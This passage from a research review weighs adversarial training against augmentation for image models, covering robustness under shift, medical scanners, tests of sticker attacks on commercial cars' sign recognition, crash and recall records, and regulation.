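| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| Stylised images | 86.6% | 53.7% |
| AugMix with penalty | 88.4% | 59.3% |

Adversarial training gains at most 1 point on corrupted images, while AugMix gains 5 and its stronger version gains 12. The comparison somewhat favors adversarial training, because the researchers chose the budget that did best on these same corruptions. They also excluded transformations that overlap with the test. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training comes closer to AugMix, with 83.4% accuracy on corrupted images compared with 86.6%, but AugMix is also more accurate on clean images.

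Adversarial training and AugMix can work together. Kireev and colleagues developed a version of adversarial training that perturbs a network's internal features as well as the input pixels. Adding it to plain AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images from 52.3% to 54.8% and left clean accuracy unchanged. Adding it to the stronger version of AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

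A team worried mainly about noisy or blurred images should therefore try augmentation first. But augmentation alone gives little protection against an attacker, and adversarial training with a small perturbation budget gives only slightly more against attacks at the usual budget.

### Robustness to attacks on shifted images

An attacker may also target a model in bad weather or on scans from a new machine. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how well robustness holds up under such conditions. They attacked 706 models on images with the 15 standard corruptions and on four natural variants each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs. Their attack was about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack and gave similar results.

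Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, 20 for those with an ℓ2 budget and 27 for ImageNet models. In the first group it fell by 30 points in fog and 32 in low contrast. The next table shows clean and robust accuracy together for five of the CIFAR-10 models, with attacks at 8/255. BDM is the most robust model on the original test images. PLAT, which comes from Kireev and colleagues, and CARD-Deck are among the best models for corrupted images:

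| Model | Clean, original | Clean, shifted | Robust, original | Robust, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PLAT, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck, WideResNet-18-2 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A shift therefore lowers both clean and robust accuracy, and for the most robust model it lowers robust accuracy more. It also makes adversarial training harder to justify. By the break-even formula, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 has higher overall accuracy than the other ResNet-18 on the original images if attackers alter more than about 19% of them. On the shifted images, this threshold rises to about 34%, because PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 16 points instead of 11 and raises accuracy under attack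 by 30 points instead of 49.

For most shifts, a model's robust accuracy on the original images predicts its robust accuracy on the shifted ones along a straight line, with R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Li, Wang and colleagues extended these lines to an imaginary model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images:

highest expected robust accuracy under shift = slope × 100 + intercept

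The estimates are 66% and 71% for the two CIFAR-10 groups and 43% for ImageNet. In ImageNet fog, the slope is only about 0.1, so a 10-point gain on ordinary images would mean a gain of about 1 point in fog. The estimates extrapolate far beyond existing models, and the straight line fits fog and low contrast less well than it fits most other shifts. Still, they suggest that better scores on RobustBench will bring much smaller gains in bad conditions.

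The averages hide some defences' failures. One method, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. A team would have to test its own model on each kind of corruption to find such a weakness.

### Natural shifts and real weather

The gains against synthetic corruption mostly disappear under natural shifts. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, models with normal and adversarial training both scored 33.2% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. A model trained with AugMix scored 31.5%, so augmentation alone did not solve the problem either.

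Adversarial training can even make models less robust when familiar clues become misleading. ObjectNet shows objects with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarially trained ResNets lose more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict, while their accuracy on ImageNet-C matches the prediction. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes models depend more on clues that merely accompany an object, such as its usual background. A driving model with this weakness might miss a pedestrian in an unexpected place. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, also found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes among models with the same architecture.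 Pre-training on more data improved robustness to natural changes.

ACDC contains real images of road scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and found that those with better average scores under synthetic corruption also did better on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation, including when snow is the only synthetic corruption. Both conclude that synthetic tests can replace collecting real bad-weather images.

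That conclusion is risky for adversarial training, which can raise average accuracy over all corruptions while lowering it in fog, so a developer who looked only at the average could choose the wrong model for foggy roads. Tests of adversarially trained segmentation models or detectors on real fog, rain or snow are hard to find, so the harm predicted from simulated fog remains unconfirmed. The closest driving evidence comes from a place-recognition study by Kira and colleagues, in which adversarially fine-tuned models lost the most clean recall where season and lighting changed a lot.

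Augmentation has more direct support. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) generated synthetic rain and wet roads, trained two segmentation networks with them and tested both on real rain from ACDC. The training improved the networks' results in real rain and had little effect on their results in clear weather.

### Other hospitals and scanners

Mouton et al. found large gains on artificially degraded medical images, but those gains do not show that a model will work in another hospital. Ghaffari Laleh et al. and Han et al. tested their models on images from other hospitals, where adversarial training did not improve clean performance. Both studies used very small perturbation budgets, so larger ones could do more harm, or possibly more good.

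Plain augmentation is not well tested here either. *Noise Injection* (2025) notes that most evaluations of added noise on chest X-rays test changes within hospitals that also supplied training data. More data may not be enough. *TRUST* (2026), a paper on breast screening, cites recent work which found that adding outside mammogram datasets with many abnormal cases does not necessarily improve results in the screening population.

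A different kind of adversarial training looks more promising. Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, argue that ordinary pixel attacks mostly add fine noise, which is unlike a change of scanner. Their attack works on the waves that make up an image. Each wave has an amplitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. The attack shifts every phase by at most ε and leaves the amplitudes alone:

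X′ = |X| · e^(i(φ + δ)), with |δ| ≤ ε

Here |X| is the amplitude, φ the phase and δ the change. The model trains with equal weight on clean and attacked images. The table gives average accuracy on hospitals or datasets that supplied no training images:

| Task and training data | Normal training | Best other method | PhaseAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, hospital C2 only | 52.1% | 72.1% | 74.3% |
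| Tissue slides, hospital C4 only | 55.6% | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Tissue slides, four hospitals | 77.9% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| Diabetic eye disease, three datasets | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.1% |

The abstract's claim of "over 20% improvement" compares PhaseAT with normal training, which did little better than guessing with slides from a single hospital. The best earlier method, which varies the amplitudes instead, comes within about 2 points of PhaseAT when both train on hospital C2. With four hospitals, PhaseAT leads by 4 points.

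The reason for the improvement is unclear. Sharshar and colleagues say that scanners mainly change the amplitudes, while the phases hold the structure of the tissue. Training a model to withstand changes in phase might therefore make it rely less on structure, which is the opposite of what they want. Their main comparison includes no ordinary pixel-based adversarial training, so it does not show how much it matters that they altered phase rather than pixels. It also omits accuracy on the hospitals used for training, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

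## Evidence from deployed vehicles and medical devices

Tests on research models can show how an attack works, but not whether it would work on a commercial product. In the first large test of sign attacks on commercial cars, the attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and succeeded every time in the other two. Crash investigations and recalls show how products fail in ordinary use. The cases discussed here involve stationary vehicles, glare, floods and faulty measurements, and none involves a known attack on the model.

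### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Each car's camera system reads road signs and displays them to the driver. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

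The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so they reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and optimised each against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They put the printed stickers on real stop signs and 25 mph signs and drove each car past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign when passing it.

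The table counts a combination as successful if the attack worked in all three runs. No combination worked only some of the time. The second column gives the success rate that the original papers reported when an attack built on one research model was tried on others:

| Attack | Reported success on other research models | Stop signs, two cars | Speed limit signs, three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
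| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

How well an attack transferred between research models poorly predicted how well it transferred to products. FTE had looked the most dangerous, and its developers had reported fooling a commercial car with it, but it never worked in these tests. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, yet it made one of the cars miss the stop sign in every run.

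The overall success rate of 6.67% is an average over cars and attacks. A vandal who puts one sticker on a public sign would probably fool few passing cars. But someone targeting the vulnerable car model could try several stickers, and two of the six stop-sign patterns worked on it every time. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

Three runs per combination leave a lot of room for error. An attack that works 30% of the time would have a 34% chance of failing all three. The researchers explain that 30 runs per sign would have taken more than ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

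The cars also drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof of the parking structure where the tests took place. At that speed, a car starting about 50 metres away takes 22 seconds to reach the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gave the cars many more chances to recognise the sign, so attacks that failed on the roof might do better on a road.

Nobody outside the companies can tell from these results whether adversarial training protected the cars, because the systems are closed and the attacks were made without direct access to the models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving conditions. The newer test shows that an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another.

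### How a car's memory of signs changes an attack

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears from view. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

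With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the detector at every moment when it could memorise the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign needs to succeed only once. The study expresses the first case as

system success = ∏ (fᵢ)^(d / (n·v·t))

The detector normally recognises the sign from a distance d, which the researchers divide into n equal ranges. In range i, the attack fools the detector in a share fᵢ of the frames. The car moves at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, so it has d/(nvt) chances to memorise the sign within each range. If a range is 5 metres long, the car drives at 10 metres per second and memorising takes a quarter of a second, it has two chances. The formula raises each fᵢ to the power of this number and multiplies the results. For a fake sign, the formula is one minus the same product with 1 − fᵢ in place of fᵢ.

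The table gives the results for hiding stop signs from research detectors, with full access to the detector:

| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden, average | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign in nearly all frames from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have recognised and remembered it. Attacks tried on detectors other than the ones they were built for succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames, but their average success rate fell to an estimated 12.6% against a car with memory.

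Memory makes it easier to trick a system into detecting a fake sign. SIB's attack for creating a stop sign had an estimated success rate of 87.6% with full access to the detector and 64.2% on other detectors, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding one. A refinement that raised a fake sign's success in single frames by 22 points added less than 2 points with memory, because the simpler attack already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

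The formula treats these chances as independent, but misses caused by a patch tend to come in runs, so the estimates for hiding attacks may be too low. Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the commercial cars. The one car without a lasting memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the car that two patterns fooled has one. The cars' detectors must therefore also differ in robustness, for reasons that Wang and colleagues could not determine.

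They left defences to future work, but their formula gives a rough idea of how adversarial training might perform in such a system. Suppose a car has five independent chances to memorise a sign, and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The attack then succeeds 59% of the time. If adversarial training reduced the 90% to 60%, the attack would succeed only 8% of the time. If the attacker instead used a fake sign that had the same chances of fooling the car each time, training would reduce the attack's success rate only from almost 100% to 99%. A modest gain in robustness could therefore help substantially against hidden signs but hardly at all against fake ones.

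A car that stores detected signs in memory can also miss a sign in many clean images and still detect it in others, so some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training might do no harm. False detections would matter more, because a single one could put a false sign into memory. Tests of robust sign detectors should therefore report false detections separately, which an average precision score does not do.

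Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control sets a car's speed using the posted limit, which it gets from both a map and a camera. When the two disagree, it uses the camera's reading, according to a crash investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026). This makes sense when the map is out of date, but it would also let a convincing fake sign override a correct map.

### Crashes in which the system did not respond to a vehicle ahead

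The crash investigation concerned BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers, brakes and accelerates on certain highways while the driver watches the road. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people died. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, records that both cars were travelling over 70 mph and that neither BlueCruise nor the separate collision system slowed them before impact.

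The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on drivers who were not paying attention and relied too much on the system. For the San Antonio crash, it also named the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause. It did not do so for the Philadelphia crash, where the driver was impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. NHTSA, whose investigation was still open at that point, thought that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at night and at highway speed appeared to be a factor in the collisions.

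Part of this failure resulted from a design decision. Ford programmed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects at high speed, from 62 mph according to NHTSA and above 65 mph according to the NTSB. At long range, the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for it could cause a rear-end crash. Even a perfect camera model would not have changed the cruise control's behaviour at those speeds.

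Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, has no such cut-off for vehicles, but it brakes only when camera and radar together give high confidence that the obstacle is real. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to be confident enough in conditions like those of the two crashes. A better camera model could help here, but adversarial training might make detection worse. Hard braking from 70 mph takes about 70 metres. At that distance, a car 1.5 metres tall is only 21 pixels high in the image from the camera assumed earlier, and adversarially trained detectors lost the largest share of their clean score on small objects.

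The second case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also requires driver supervision and relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. Tesla's cars have software that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. The agency also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

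Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

Adversarial training does not obviously help with either part of this failure. It made image classifiers less accurate in simulated fog, even when the training attacks were tiny, and the experiments described earlier did not test glare. The missing warnings are a failure to recognise uncertainty, and adversarially trained models with higher accuracy did not reliably rank their own errors better. Training on images with glare and dust would address the problem more directly, and adding a second type of sensor might too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026),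 a letter to Tesla, asks for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

### Failures of planning and failures without a known cause

A car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the cars may slow down but fail to stop after detecting standing water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because the system had reacted to the water, the fault looks like a planning failure, which a more robust detector would not correct.

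A crash can also happen when perception works. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a parked vehicle. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6. This is the company's own account, and the case was still under investigation.

Other records do not separate perception failures from planning failures. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, which had happened at least 13 times. According to Motor1, the planned fix was to help the cars both detect such zones and avoid entering them, so either function may have failed. The cars could have missed a sign or a row of cones, or detected them and misjudged which lane was closed.

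Waymo cars also drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop signs. The company updated its software in November 2025, but Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that most incidents happened after the update. NHTSA opened a new investigation to find out why. The investigation began on November 6, 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026).

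The table summarises the main cases:

| Case | Reported failure | Was perception a cause? | Would tested forms of adversarial training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, San Antonio | No response to a stationary car at night | Yes, together with a deliberate speed cut-off | Unlikely; may weaken detection of distant cars |
| BlueCruise, Philadelphia | No response to stationary cars at night | NHTSA considers it an apparent factor; the NTSB does not list it as a cause | Unlikely, for the same reason |
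| Tesla FSD | Vehicle ahead lost in poor visibility, with no timely warning | Yes | Harmful in simulated fog; no evidence on glare |
| Waymo, floods | Slowed for water but did not stop | No | No |
| Waymo, construction zones | Entered closed sections of freeway | Unclear | Unknown |
| Waymo, school buses | Passed stopped buses | Unclear | Unknown |

NHTSA reviewed video of 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving cars operated by Avride, another robotaxi company. The cars merged into other vehicles, failed to slow behind them or hit stationary objects. The agency described this as possible "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", as quoted by the Dallas Observer in *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. That description concerns driving behaviour, but a car might also hit a stationary object because it failed to detect the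 object.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medical device records are even less specific about why a model failed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, found that recalls of AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were uncommon, tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the 950 devices authorised through November 2024 had been recalled, in 182 recall events, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

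The most common causes of recalls were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function. A device that freezes before it gives an answer has a software or hardware problem that adversarial training cannot solve. Diagnostic and measurement errors could include a model misreading a scan, but a wrong unit or a badly calibrated sensor would also produce them, and not every AI-enabled device reads images. The recall categories therefore don't show how many of the failures were perception failures.

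Some failures arise from the way people use a device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 authorised AI devices, estimated that devices with incorrect-use problems had a recall rate 3.33 times as high as others. Plausible values ranged from 0.97 to 10.71, so there may be no difference. Missing information about clinical studies was also associated with more recalls. A hospital could reduce failures from incorrect use with better testing and training of staff, but a more robust model would still give a wrong answer if somebody used it on the wrong kind of patient.

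The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the JAMA Health Forum letter. A low recall rate does not show that a device is accurate, because recalls normally follow defects, and an expected rate of error is not a defect. If a manufacturer states that its model finds 90 of 100 sick patients, the ten it misses are no reason for a recall. A drop in sensitivity from 97% to 90%, as in the screening example above, could therefore harm many patients without appearing in these statistics.

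Accuracy lost to adversarial training is harder to detect in devices without clinical validation. A hospital cannot measure the loss on its own patients unless it knows how accurate the model was on them before the training. Recalls cannot provide this information because they are counted by product, not by scan. A single recall may concern an error that affected anywhere from a few patients to thousands.

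### Why the records cannot show how often attacks happen

The break-even formula requires the share of inputs that attackers alter, which cannot be calculated from incident records because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A driver who brakes for a stop sign that the car missed may never report the error. If the car runs the sign, investigators would have to recover the camera images, find the attacker's sticker on the sign and establish that it caused the error. A cleaning crew or heavy rain could remove the sticker before they find it.

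Even after serious crashes, the data can be incomplete. The NTSB found that none of the Mach-E's recorders stored whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was active or which speed limit it had detected. If a fake speed limit had fooled such a system, the recorders would not have preserved the false reading. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

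The number of miles driven with the system is also uncertain. NHTSA's letter of July 2026 asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in every driving mode, because nine crashes over one million miles would be a far higher rate than nine over one billion. The letter also requested the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would help more than a crash count in determining whether the cameras or the warnings had failed.

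Totals across companies have the same weakness. The Dallas Observer reports that NHTSA counted 118 crashes of automated driving systems in January, 88 in February and 31 in March. Without knowing the mileage and how many reports arrived late, nobody can conclude that the systems became safer. The counts also do not separate crashes caused by perception errors from those caused by planning errors or by other drivers.

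Some records contain little more than an allegation. In NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner claims that Tesla robotaxis drive too fast near schools and links to three videos. The document gives no cause. The car might have missed the sign, misread the hours when the limit applies, or ignored a limit it had read correctly. An attacker could cause only some of these errors by altering the sign.

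The absence of recorded attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they do not happen. Investigators or drivers would have a good chance of noticing a widespread campaign against road signs, because it would probably cause many similar failures in the same places. A few isolated attacks, or a slight alteration to a scan to support a false insurance claim, could escape notice much more easily.

### What regulators require

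US road-safety agencies have concentrated on drivers, warnings and records. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB issued six new recommendations, which call for automatic crash notification, better data recording, more effective driver-monitoring cameras, federal guidelines for partial automation and changes to BlueCruise. None mentions adversarial attacks, but better recording would help to identify them, particularly if it included what the perception system had detected.

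In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the data and documentation needed to show that AI-enabled medical devices are safe and effective, Healthcare Brew reports. Such guidance can affect adversarial training indirectly, because a manufacturer that applies adversarial training to a cleared product changes the model's accuracy on ordinary patients and would need evidence that the new version is still good enough. TechTarget (2025) describes separate guidance, completed at the end of 2024, as non-binding recommendations to simplify approval. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices.

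As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. It does not prescribe adversarial training, so a manufacturer could instead restrict access to the model, detect altered inputs or combine several sensors. Because the article also requires accuracy, a defence that made a diagnostic model much worse on ordinary scans could itself create a compliance problem.

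### Would a real attacker use an adversarial example?

Apruzzese and colleagues summed up one position in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the paper's industry and university researchers could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to build an adversarial example. On this view, criminals choose the easiest method that works. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network security systems are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model, and that most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

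Those two papers concern software that looks for intruders in network traffic, where an attacker has to keep the altered traffic working. Images are less restrictive, because almost any pattern of pixels is a valid image. But the argument about attackers' effort also applies to cars. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can steal it or paint over it. An adversarial sticker has an advantage only if the attacker wants machines to misread a sign that people still read correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found that attackers have other methods, and that it was unclear how the usual research assumptions apply to deployed vision models.

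Black-box attacks do not need the target's gradients, so withholding them protects a deployed system less than it seems to. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one. The two successful sign attacks came from public detectors, and the person placing the sticker needed no access to the car's software. Developing the attacks took technical skill, but once someone has published a working pattern, others only have to print it.

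Supporters of early defence can cite this gap between designing an attack and copying it. Cars stay on the road for many years, so a manufacturer that waits for the first known attack may by then have many vulnerable cars in use. The victims of that attack would also suffer for the delay. Tests using old, published methods found one vulnerable car among four, so the concern is not only theoretical.

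The opposing argument is that adversarial training lowers accuracy from the first day but helps only once attacks begin. A company that can update its cars quickly may therefore reasonably develop and test a robust model, then hold it in reserve until it is needed. Waymo restricted its cars' operation on the same day that one entered floodwater. Fast responses do not always solve the problem, however. More Waymo cars later stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and an earlier update to address school-bus incidents did not end them.

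The choice also depends on what an attacker could gain. The billing fraud described earlier offers a direct profit, and the attacker can tell whether it worked by whether the claim succeeds. Hiding a stop sign from passing cars offers no obvious income and can fail on most of them. Attackers therefore have a clearer motive in medical billing, though choosing among genuine scans may still be an easier way to commit fraud than altering one.
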